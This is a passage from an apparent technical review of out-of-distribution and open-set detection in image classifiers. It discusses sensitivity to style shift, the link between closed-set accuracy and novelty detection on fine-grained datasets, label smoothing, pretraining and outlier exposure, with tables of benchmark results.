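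The effect is visible in a single photograph of an ostrich. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on it, and the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the softmax baseline and three newer scores all ranked the photograph as more familiar than over 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After the zoom, that figure fell to 95% for the baseline, 84% for the energy score and about 61% for ViM and ReAct.

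These false alarms matter most when the classifier is right. The next table shows the share of correctly classified images that each detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 |

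ViM rejects only slightly more ordinary images than the baseline does, but far more corrupted ones. Mahalanobis distance already rejects most of the ordinary images, so style causes only part of its false alarms.

Some of this sensitivity doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran detectors on ResNet-50s with random weights, which have no known classes. The AUROC was above 50% for blurred images and below 50% for noisy ones, but close to 50% for ImageNet-OOD. Blur and noise change the size of the activations even in an untrained network, and this changes the detectors' scores.

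### Whether a detector should flag a new style

Whether these rejections are errors depends on the detector's purpose. Park and colleagues want an X-ray diagnosis model to flag images with unusual brightness, so that staff can adjust the machine to match the conditions the model was trained for. The brightness is easy to correct, and a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm. Tajwar and colleagues mention earlier work that treated unseen corruptions of known classes as the anomalies to detect.

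*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same three ImageNet variants as Zhang and colleagues but counts them as OOD, because a network's output on such images may be unreliable. If a detector rejects a drawing of a dog, the rejection is therefore correct in this evaluation but an error in Zhang and colleagues'.

Other researchers think that a model should cope with the new style. Yang, Zhou and Liu point out that generalising beyond the training data is the main goal of machine learning. Their example is a system that learns to recognise COVID-19 from one source's chest X-rays and then has to work with images from other hospitals and machines. If it rejected every image from a new scanner, it would be useless at any hospital that used that scanner.

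Li and colleagues also cite images from different machines and hospitals, roads in different cities and speech in different accents as reasons to build robust models, and they contrast this aim with the popular practice of detecting shifts. The two aims conflict when the detector uses only the classifier's features, because making the classifier more invariant to style removes some of the signal needed to detect a change in style.

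Park and colleagues do not rule out either aim. They prefer generalisation for uses such as an online image classifier, where nobody controls the inputs and mistakes do little harm.

A further option is failure detection, in which a rejection counts as correct if the classifier was wrong. A detector should then accept a drawing that the classifier labels correctly, and reject one that it mislabels, along with every image of a novel class. The softmax baseline beat the other eight detectors in all five of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's failure-detection tests. With corrupted ImageNet images as the known data, it reached 80.8%, compared with 70.7% for ViM and 57.1% for Mahalanobis distance. This rule suits a hospital that wants to avoid wrong diagnoses, but staff won't learn from it that the scanner needs adjusting.

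Detecting mild changes of style in single images is also difficult. *DisCoPatch* (2025) reports how well a detector based on BEiTv2, a large image transformer, identified corrupted ImageNet images. The detector's AUROC rose from 70.0% for the lightest fog to 97.0% for the heaviest, but only from 54.2% to 62.2% for changes in brightness. A model that estimates how likely an image is can even assign higher likelihoods to corrupted images than to clean ones. *CovariateFlow*, the model in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), usually did this when it used likelihood alone, resulting in an average AUROC of 25.8%.

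A changed scanner, however, affects every image it produces, so a hospital can look for the change across many images. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 54.2% corresponds to a shift of 0.15 standard deviations. Over 1,000 images, that shift would move the average score by nearly five standard errors. Staff could therefore notice the change from the average even if the system still accepts individual images.

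### Attempts to separate style from class

Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove the effect of style from the score itself. Their method, SEM, fits one probability model to the last-layer features $h$ and another to the first-layer statistics $s$, then subtracts:

$$\text{SEM} = \log p(h) - \log p(s),$$

where a high value means familiar. If a new style lowers both terms by 10, the score stays the same. If a new class lowers only $\log p(h)$, by 6, the score falls by 6. This assumes that style and class are independent and that a change of style affects both terms equally.

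On the digit test with new styles, SEM averaged an AUROC of 88.5% on the near sets, and Mahalanobis distance averaged 69.8%. But the model of the last-layer features alone reached 87.3%, so subtracting the style term added little. The subtraction helped more on the far sets, where it raised the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%. It may overcorrect when a novel image has a very unusual style. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, SEM accepted 99.7% of handwritten digits as known at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images.

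The toy example suggests another approach, which is to train on more varied images. AugMix trains a classifier on randomly altered versions of each image. On Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum ImageNet test, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax baseline from 60.8% to 63.1%. SHE, a feature score that compares an input with stored patterns for each class, improved much more, from 61.2% to 69.7%. On the far-OOD sets, SHE's AUROC hardly changed.

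MOS had the smallest drop in that test, losing 6.7 points on the near sets to end at 66.2%. It sorts classes into broader groups and trains the network on both the classes and the groups. This could explain the smaller loss, since a drawing may be hard to assign to a breed but still easy to recognise as a dog.

Large-scale pretraining doesn't remove this sensitivity to style. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors based on CLIP and reported results separately for each source of known images. AUROC was highest with ordinary ImageNet photographs, followed by ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. It was more than 20 points lower with ImageNet-C than with the ordinary photographs. Methods that adapt CLIP with a few training examples per class lost more on ImageNet-R than methods that use CLIP unchanged.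 The examples were ordinary photographs, so the adaptation probably tied the detectors more closely to that style.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, instead let the reference points move with the style. They consider a camera in changing weather, where fog affects known and novel objects alike. In their tests on corrupted images, detectors that relied on training-data statistics fell to an AUROC of around 50%. But the known and novel images remained separable along a line in feature space, and the line moved as the corruption changed.

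Their detector, DART, estimates this line from unlabelled test images:

1. It splits the first batch into probable known and novel images by maximum softmax probability and averages the features of each group. These averages are its two prototypes.
2. For each image in the next batch, it measures the distances $d_I$ and $d_O$ to the known and novel prototypes. The score is $d_O/(d_I+d_O)$, so an image at distances of 2 and 6 scores 0.75 and probably belongs to a known class.
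3. It splits the new batch by this score, discards outliers and moves both prototypes towards the new averages.
4. It repeats this at several layers and averages the scores, because blur and noise affect different layers.

The toy example shows why this can work. In drawings, dogs average (0, 3) and wolves (2, 3). Prototypes at those two points differ only in the object coordinate, and a score along the line between them has an AUROC of 92%, compared with 59% for the distance to the old dog mean. A change that moves all features by the same amount cancels out of this score.

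On ImageNet, DART's AUROC was at least 9 points higher than earlier methods' on corrupted images and 5 points higher on clean ones. These gains depend on favourable conditions. In the main tests, half of every batch was novel and the same corruption affected both halves. Step 3 would divide a batch into two groups even if it contained no novel images, so it might separate known objects photographed by day from those photographed by night. The novel data also consisted mostly of textures, scenes and other far-OOD images, so the tests don't show whether DART could track the much smaller difference between a dog and a wolf in the fog.

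## Fine-grained open-set recognition and closed-set accuracy

Fine-grained datasets reduce the influence of background and style because every photograph in a given dataset shows the same kind of object, such as a bird, a car or an aircraft. This makes them useful for checking Vaze and colleagues' finding that networks with higher closed-set accuracy (accuracy on test images of the known classes) were also better at rejecting novel classes.

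### One kind of difference between classes

Whether a class counts as new depends on how the known classes are defined. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on two animals, a Labrador and a British Shorthair cat. A poodle is new if the classes are breeds, but not if they are "dog" and "cat". The training images fit both definitions, so the network can't learn from them which one applies.

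Older open-set tests have the same weakness. In one, the known classes are four kinds of vehicle from CIFAR-10, and the novel classes come from CIFAR-100 and can include bees, porcupines and babies. These images differ from vehicles in so many ways that a good score doesn't show which difference the detector responded to.

In a set of a hundred bird species, the classes differ consistently only in species. The network has to learn bills, plumage and markings to tell them apart, and a new species differs from the known ones in the same kinds of detail. Background does little to reveal a new species and can still mislead a detector, since a novel gull over water shares its setting with known gulls.

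Networks for fine-grained classification usually start from ImageNet weights, but ImageNet has classes that overlap with these birds, cars and aircraft, so a network could already have seen classes that the test treats as novel. Vaze and colleagues instead started from a ResNet-50 trained without labels on Places, a dataset of scenes.

### Scores on birds, cars and aircraft

Vaze and colleagues compared the maximum logit with ARPL, a method that learns a "reciprocal point" for each class to represent everything outside that class. ARPL classifies an image as familiar if its feature lies far from at least one of these points. The table gives their AUROC on the easy and hard novel classes.

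| Known classes | ARPL, easy | ARPL, hard | Maximum logit, easy | Maximum logit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 83.5 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 87.0 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet | 79.3 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 72.8 |

The maximum logit scores about 9 points lower on hard birds than on easy ones, and about 8 points lower on hard aircraft than on easy ones. This table merges the medium and hard bird species, but average precision is available for each group separately. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are novel, averaged over thresholds. It falls from 67.1% on easy species to 58.2% on medium ones and 47.2% on hard ones, although the three groups have similar numbers of images. Detection of novel birds therefore gets worse at each step in the grading by visible traits.

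A network that rarely misclassifies known cars still often accepts novel cars that closely resemble them. Vaze and colleagues report the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which combines accuracy and detection. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images the system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of novel images it accepts. With a perfect detector, OSCR would equal the closed-set accuracy, which was 97.1% for cars. With the maximum logit as the detection score, OSCR was 92.2% on easy novel cars and 81.1% on hard ones, which resemble the known cars more closely.

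### Accuracy and detection across models

The claim that closed-set accuracy correlates with open-set detection first came from small benchmarks. Vaze and colleagues trained a lightweight convolutional network the ordinary way and with two versions of ARPL, and found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC.

That figure covers several datasets, including MNIST digits and Tiny ImageNet. Digits are easy to classify and new digits are fairly easy to spot, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet. These differences between datasets would produce a strong correlation even if improving a classifier on one dataset did not improve detection. Vaze and colleagues also note that the trend looks less clear at very high accuracies.

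ImageNet provides a better test because the data stay the same and only the network changes. Across convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, the correlation was 0.88 on the hard novel classes and 0.63 on the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 on the hard classes and 1.00 on the easy ones. Across four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, it was 0.97. Networks in one family share a design and often a training recipe, so these near-perfect correlations mostly describe what happens when a network gets larger.

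The one vision transformer was an exception. Vaze and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on the full ImageNet database, which includes the classes used as novel ones in the test.

Bahavan and colleagues report more recent figures for the fine-grained sets but don't examine the correlation. They trained a ResNet-50 with four methods that arrange features by class on a sphere. The table lists the methods in order of accuracy, with each method's AUROC for the maximum logit on the hard novel classes.

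| Training method | Birds, accuracy | Birds, AUROC | Aircraft, accuracy | Aircraft, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 71.7 | 68.7 | 81.2 | 75.4 |
| SpHOR-Lite | 74.2 | 69.4 | 83.5 | 74.0 |
| ConOSR | 75.9 | 69.9 | 85.7 | 77.6 |
| SpHOR | 77.1 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 76.9 |

On birds, AUROC rises with accuracy, but by only 2 points for a 5-point accuracy gain. On aircraft, higher accuracy doesn't always bring better detection. SpHOR-Lite is more accurate than supervised contrastive training but detects novel aircraft less well, trailing by nearly 5 points on the easy ones. The hard-set differences between neighbouring methods are about as large as the variation between training runs.

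### Improving a single network

A correlation across models doesn't show that raising one model's accuracy will improve its detection. Vaze and colleagues tested this more directly by changing how they trained one network on Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones. Each row of the table keeps the earlier changes and adds another, except that RandAugment replaces the random crops. All the AUROCs use the maximum logit as the detection score.

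The last column estimates the AUROC for correctly classified known images alone. As in the earlier comparison of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correction assumes that misclassified known images are indistinguishable from novel ones.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC without errors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops | 64.3 | 69.6 | 80.5 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 | 81.9 |
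| Stronger augmentation (RandAugment) | 79.8 | 76.6 | 83.3 |
| 600 epochs with restarts | 82.5 | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| Gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.4 | 84.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 | 89.2 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 | 89.9 |

The correlation between accuracy and AUROC in this experiment was 0.93, but the two did not rise at the same rate. The longer training and new schedule in the second row added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 of AUROC.

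Fewer classification errors can explain much of the early progress. If the AUROC for correctly classified images had stayed at 80.5%, the rise in accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% would still have raised the overall AUROC by about 6 points, out of a total gain of 13.4. The rest would have to come from better separation between novel images and correctly classified known ones, and most of that improvement appeared with label smoothing.

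The experiment also casts doubt on earlier claims of progress. Papers had compared new methods with a softmax baseline that scored 57.7% on Tiny ImageNet, using a network trained for only 30 epochs. With better training, the same baseline reached 82.7%. Across six benchmarks, the maximum logit with better training averaged 15.6 points above the published baseline. When Vaze and colleagues applied the same improvements to the strongest version of ARPL, its average was within 0.03 points of the maximum logit's.

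### What calibration does and doesn't imply

Vaze and colleagues offer calibration as a theoretical reason for the link. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Among images that receive 80% confidence, for example, it should classify 80% correctly. The argument goes as follows:

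1. With unlimited training data, a classifier that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss is perfectly calibrated.
2. A network with a lower test error is probably closer to that ideal, so it should be better calibrated.
3. A calibrated network has low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. It is always wrong about a novel class, so its confidence there should be low.

A classifier can be calibrated without being accurate, and vice versa, but the second step assumes that the two occur together. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 equally common bird species a probability of 1% for every photograph. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 1% of the time, but its AUROC for novel species is 50% because its confidence never changes.

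The third step has a more serious gap, because calibration on the known classes is an average over images of those classes only. Suppose a network gives 90% confidence to 100 photographs of known birds and gets 90 of them right. It could give the same confidence to 100 photographs of novel birds and still be calibrated on the known classes. Across all 200 photographs, it would be right only 45% of the time at 90% confidence. Training doesn't prevent this, because the loss is also computed only on known birds.

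Calibration also can't explain the results for the maximum logit. Dividing every logit by the same positive number changes the probabilities and can make a badly calibrated network well calibrated. It doesn't change the predicted classes or the order in which the maximum logit ranks the images, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same.

Closed-set accuracy can improve while OOD detection gets worse. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that label smoothing improved accuracy and calibration but worsened OOD detection at every strength tried.

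A classifier can also have low confidence in a known image for good reason. Li and colleagues tested output scores on ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several known classes and so have more than one correct label. The AUROC for separating these photographs from the novel classes of ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. A calibrated classifier should divide its probability among the correct labels, and the detector then wrongly treats the low confidence as a sign of novelty. The opposite error occurs when a novel bird has the markings of a single known species, and the detector classes it as known.

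### Longer features for known classes

Vaze and colleagues' second explanation concerns feature length. In their network with six known CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of known and novel test images had similar lengths at the start of training, but the vectors of known images then grew much more.

For an image of class $c$, and with no bias terms, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-w_c^\top h+\log\sum_j e^{w_j^\top h}.$$

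When the network classifies an image correctly, a longer feature vector lowers this loss. When it misclassifies a difficult training image, it can lower the loss by reducing the logits of the wrong classes. With two features, that requires a shorter vector. With 128 features, the network could reduce those logits in other ways, but Vaze and colleagues still observed shorter vectors. They suggest that a stronger classifier lengthens the vectors of known images but keeps them short for images it is uncertain about, and that novel images tend to get short vectors too.

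This is another reason to prefer the maximum logit, because the softmax discards much of the information about length. With the improved training, switching from the maximum softmax probability to the maximum logit raised AUROC on all six small benchmarks, including by 0.3 points on Tiny ImageNet and 3.5 on CIFAR-10.

The explanation depends on the classifier's prediction for the novel image being uncertain, so it may not apply to a new species that closely resembles a single known one.

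The gain from the maximum logit also varies. *TriScore* (2026) compares detectors on four similar splits of small datasets. The average AUROC across the four is 84.6% for the maximum logit, 83.4% for the softmax baseline and 84.9% for a nearest-neighbour score. On the split with six known CIFAR-10 classes, the softmax baseline beats the maximum logit by 0.8 points.

### Augmentations that raise accuracy but harm detection

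Some training changes improve accuracy but make detection worse. Jia, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation*, trained seven convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet with different kinds of augmentation. Three kinds alter a single image, for example by covering part of it. Two others combine images and mix their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and MixUp blends two images.

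All three single-image methods raised both accuracy and AUROC on all seven networks. CutMix and MixUp also raised accuracy on all seven, but lowered AUROC on each. The table gives accuracy, then AUROC, for four of the networks.

| Network | No added augmentation | CutOut (one image) | CutMix (two images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 86.7 / 84.0 | 86.8 / 84.1 | 87.1 / 82.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.2 / 83.8 | 86.4 / 84.3 | 87.4 / 83.4 |
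| MobileNetV2 | 83.2 / 81.3 | 84.2 / 82.0 | 86.3 / 78.8 |
| VGG-16 | 80.9 / 80.8 | 82.4 / 81.2 | 84.3 / 75.0 |

On VGG-16, CutMix raised accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered AUROC by 5.9 points. On ResNet-50, AUROC fell by less than half a point, so the size of the harm depends on the network.

Jia and colleagues found that CutMix reduced feature norms and logits, and also reduced the difference in both between known and novel images. The mixed labels help explain this, because if an image is half cat and half dog, the loss is lowest when the cat and dog logits are equal, and making one much larger than the other increases it. Jia and colleagues also found that the margins between classes shrank most for similar classes, which would make novel classes that resemble several known ones harder to detect.

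Training the network to imitate a second network trained without mixed images recovered part of the drop in AUROC. On VGG-16 with CutMix, imitation raised AUROC from 75.0% to 78.2%, still below the 80.8% of the VGG-16 trained with neither CutMix nor imitation. The VGG-16 trained with both had an accuracy of 85.0%, the highest of any VGG-16 in the comparison.

These results are stronger causal evidence than a correlation across architectures because only the training changes. Higher accuracy can come with better or worse detection, depending on how the change in training affects the features.

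### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a training label that gives all the probability to one class with a softer one. If $y$ is the original label vector, $C$ the number of classes and $\epsilon$ the strength, the new label is

$$y' = (1-\epsilon)\,y+\frac{\epsilon}{C}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. With 100 species and $\epsilon=0.3$, the right species gets 70.3% and each of the others 0.3%.

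With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the right logit pulls further ahead of the rest. With smoothed labels, it reaches its minimum when the right logit leads every other one by

$$\ln\!\left(1+\frac{C(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\right),$$

which is about 5.5 in this example. A longer feature vector that widens the lead beyond this increases the loss. Smoothing could therefore reduce the difference in length that helps the maximum logit.

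Published results on label smoothing conflict. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* found that stronger smoothing harmed detection more. It compares smoothing to outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when an image is novel. Smoothing adds the same kind of target to the loss for known images, so the network's outputs for them become more like those wanted for novel images.

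*Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports the opposite for a detector that uses the distance to nearby training features. On Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CelebA, label smoothing usually helped at every layer of the network. Earlier work had shown that smoothing pulls the training features of each class into a tight cluster, which would make a novel feature easier to detect if it falls outside the clusters, but not if it falls inside one.

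However, the choice of score can't explain all the disagreement, because Vaze and colleagues gained 4.6 points on Tiny ImageNet with the maximum logit. They chose the strength of smoothing by accuracy on held-out known images, which led them to use no smoothing on the other five small benchmarks.

Bahavan and colleagues' results on the fine-grained sets suggest that similarity matters too. They compared supervised contrastive training with and without smoothing, using the softmax baseline as the detector.

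| Known classes | Easy, without → with smoothing | Hard, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 74.9 → 76.7 | 66.5 → 68.8 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 77.1 → 80.3 | 75.5 → 74.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 86.4 → 88.5 | 78.8 → 78.7 |

Smoothing helped on all three easy sets but, among the hard sets, only on birds. In these networks, smoothing affected only the features. Bahavan and colleagues then trained the final layer with ordinary labels, which did not limit how far the largest logit could exceed the others.

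### SmoothOperator

Bahavan and colleagues' own method, SmoothOperator, varies the strength of smoothing from image to image. It measures how clearly the image belongs to its class with the margin $u$, the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the right one. The strength is then

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{2\epsilon}{1+e^{|\alpha|u_i}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the usual strength and $\alpha$ controls how much it varies. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and $|\alpha|=3$, a clearly classified image with $u=-0.9$ gets a strength of 0.56. An image on the border between two classes, with $u=0$, gets 0.30, and a misclassified one with $u=0.5$ gets 0.11.

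The training losses have one part that pulls an image towards its own class and another that spreads images or classes apart. Bahavan and colleagues prove that smoothing changes only the first part. Strong smoothing therefore weakens the pull on images that already fit their class, while weak smoothing keeps a strong pull on ambiguous images.

The gains are small. The improvement of up to 4.7% cited in the abstract is a relative change in a single OSCR result, from 64.5% to 67.5% on hard aircraft. The following AUROC changes are for SpHOR, the most accurate of the four training methods, used with the maximum logit.

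| Known classes | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 82.2 → 83.0 | 70.9 → 71.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 85.9 → 86.1 | 76.9 → 77.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 90.4 → 91.0 | 81.2 → 81.3 |

These numbers can't fairly be compared with Vaze and colleagues' 79.3% on hard birds, because Bahavan and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide instead of 448, which may make fine markings hard to see. Their closed-set accuracy on birds was also lower, at 77.3% compared with 86.2%.

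Most of the benefit on hard classes also seems to come from the rise in average smoothing strength during training, rather than from adjusting the strength for each image. The average rises as the network grows more confident. For SpHOR on birds, it went from 0.30 to 0.52. A control experiment gave every image in a batch the batch's average strength. Over all methods and datasets, SmoothOperator raised OSCR on the hard sets by about 0.54 points, and the control raised it by about 0.49. A gradual increase in smoothing would probably have worked nearly as well.

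### Logit, distance and norm scores on fine-grained classes

Bahavan and colleagues tested several scores on the same networks, so their results show whether the maximum logit keeps its advantage when novel classes resemble the training classes. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by an average similarity to nearby training features, so it is partly a distance score. PostMax divides the maximum logit by the feature norm before converting it to a probability. The table gives AUROCs for SpHOR without SmoothOperator, with easy classes first in each cell.

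| Score | CUB birds | FGVC-Aircraft | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.8 / 72.2 | 84.4 / 78.0 | 90.3 / 81.4 |
| Maximum logit | 82.2 / 70.9 | 85.9 / 76.9 | 90.4 / 81.2 |
| PostMax | 82.5 / 71.0 | 86.3 / 75.7 | 90.3 / 81.1 |
| NNGuide | 77.8 / 66.5 | 83.0 / 76.0 | 88.2 / 80.0 |
| Feature norm | 56.6 / 58.4 | 60.3 / 65.8 | 63.1 / 61.5 |

The maximum logit beats the softmax baseline on all three easy sets but loses to it on all three hard ones. The other training methods show a similar pattern. Across four methods and three datasets, the maximum logit is ahead in all 12 comparisons on easy classes, by 1.4 points on average, and behind in 10 of 12 on hard classes, mostly by less than a point. The extra information in the logits therefore seems to help mainly with novel classes that are less like the known ones.

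Feature norm is a weak score in these networks, but how well it works depends heavily on training. With supervised contrastive training, it reaches 75.2% on hard cars, only 4 points below the maximum logit. SmoothOperator improved the norm score by an average of 1.6 points on the hard sets. The directions of novel features moved slightly closer to those of known ones, so its gains may come from feature length rather than direction.

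Without SmoothOperator, NNGuide does worse than the maximum logit in 23 of 24 comparisons. This is evidence against using neighbouring features as an added signal on these splits, but only indirect evidence about plain nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance. ARPL's distances also did worse than the maximum logit on birds and aircraft in Vaze and colleagues' tests, but the two methods differed in training as well as in score.

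### Accuracy as a guide to Mahalanobis distance

The link between closed-set accuracy and detection is weakest for detectors that don't use the classifier's outputs. Janiak and colleagues compared Mahalanobis scores across a wide range of pretrained transformers, with ImageNet as the known data. Models that were over 10 points more accurate than others were often no better at detection. There was only a mild trend for networks pretrained on the larger database to do better than those trained on ImageNet alone, and for larger versions of the pretrained networks to do better still.

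With relative Mahalanobis distance, some networks that were pretrained but not fine-tuned on the known classes also matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on NINCO. Higher accuracy didn't mean better detection for Müller and Hein's two transformers, described earlier, since the more accurate one accepted nearly twice as many NINCO images.

This doesn't directly contradict Vaze and colleagues, who mostly tested output scores. A more accurate network separates the known classes better, so scores computed from its logits tend to improve. Mahalanobis distance also depends on directions that have little effect on classification and on how the feature vectors vary in length, so it can give very different results for two equally accurate networks.

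The advantage of the maximum logit doesn't carry over reliably to these networks. Janiak and colleagues report the average FPR@95 over two near and three far test sets for 12 networks.

| Score | ViT-L | DeiT3-L | Average of 12 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 44.8 | 58.1 | 52.7 |
| Maximum logit | 29.8 | 65.9 | 53.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.3 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| ViM | 25.0 | 39.7 | 38.2 |

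The maximum logit beats the softmax baseline on only 5 of the 12 networks. ViT-L and DeiT3-L are both large transformers pretrained on the full ImageNet database, yet the maximum logit accepts 15 percentage points fewer novel images than the baseline on one and 8 points more on the other. The feature scores do much better on average here than either output score, unlike on the fine-grained splits, but three of the five test sets are far-OOD, which favours the feature scores. Several of the networks had also trained on the full ImageNet database, the source of SSB-Hard's novel classes, so SSB-Hard doesn't test whether those networks can detect classes they have never seen.

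## Adding information from pretraining, outlier examples and other layers

If the last layer gives a wolf and a dog the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them. The information that distinguishes them has to come from elsewhere, such as pretraining on other images, examples of unfamiliar inputs, an earlier layer, or a second network that guides training.

### Pretraining on a larger image collection

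A network that learns thousands of classes during pretraining needs many details that a classifier for a hundred classes could ignore. Some of these details remain after fine-tuning on the known classes.

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) showed how much pretraining could help detect near-OOD classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, the best earlier AUROC was about 85%. A ViT-B/16 transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet database and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 95.5% with Mahalanobis distance, and a version combined with a ResNet-50 reached 96.2%. The researchers also sorted images from the two datasets by eye and estimated their own AUROC at 96%.

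The next table compares several pretrained networks after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. BiT is a family of ResNets, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor the attention mechanism of transformers.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50x1 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT, ResNet-101x3 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
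| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned for fewer steps | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

Pretraining on a large dataset doesn't guarantee good detection. The larger BiT network is slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16 but scores 5 points lower at detection with Mahalanobis distance. The smaller BiT network scores below the earlier 85%. Fort and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps some architectures more than others.

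The last two rows show how much the pretraining labels matter. The two networks are about equally accurate, but the one pretrained with labels is 4 points better with Mahalanobis distance and nearly 8 points better with the softmax baseline.

Pretraining takes a large image collection and a lot of computation, although designers can often download a pretrained network instead. Pretraining also makes it less clear what a detection test measures, because the network has already been trained on so many images.

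### Pretraining classes that overlap the novel ones

Fort and colleagues' transformers were pretrained on the full ImageNet database, which includes labelled photographs of dogs, cats, frogs, trucks and airplanes. The networks had therefore already learned from examples of the kinds of object that later served as novel CIFAR-10 classes, even though fine-tuning left those classes out. This may be one reason the pretraining labels helped, although labels also teach a network distinctions that have nothing to do with CIFAR-10.

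Li and colleagues found clearer signs of this effect when they tested 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD with the softmax baseline. AUROC rose roughly in line with accuracy up to an accuracy of about 75%, but varied much more among more accurate networks. It jumped, with almost no change in accuracy, for the best transformers and convolutional networks pretrained on the full ImageNet database, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images.

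Whether such a gain carries over to practice depends on the use. A wildlife camera may photograph a common animal that its classifier doesn't cover but its pretraining data does, and the pretrained features then help as much as they did in the test. A factory camera may photograph a defect that nobody has photographed before, and a test whose novel classes overlap with the pretraining data would overestimate how well the detector catches it. Vaze and colleagues avoided most of the overlap by pretraining on scenes, but this made the features less suited to objects.

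Some novel classes remain hard to detect even with very large pretrained networks. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD and found that the error of their linear oracle fell only slowly with scale. The largest network, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, still had an oracle error over 5%, although its pretraining data very likely included many of the same ordinary objects.

Ordinary detectors had much higher error rates. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the softmax baseline accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2. The maximum logit's rate fell further, from 80.4% to 44.8%. Scale therefore helped considerably, but the better detector still accepted nearly half of the novel images.

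### Outlier exposure

Pretraining adds general knowledge about images. Outlier exposure instead shows the classifier examples that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the method and reported large improvements on image and text tasks. For a classifier with $C$ classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x')\Big],$$

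where $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$, $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of outliers and $\alpha$ sets their weight. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when an outlier gets the same probability for every class. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% adds 3.08 to the second term, and one with a third for each class adds 1.10.

The outliers need no labels, but someone has to collect them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this means scraping, curating or downloading data unlike the training data.

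For near classes, the choice of outliers determines which distinctions the network learns. If the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks that confused dogs with cats is trained with house numbers as outliers, it can lower the second term by recognising digits, without learning to separate dogs from cats. If the outliers include foxes and rabbits, fur and ears are no longer enough to identify a cat, so the network has to learn finer details, some of which may also separate cats from dogs.

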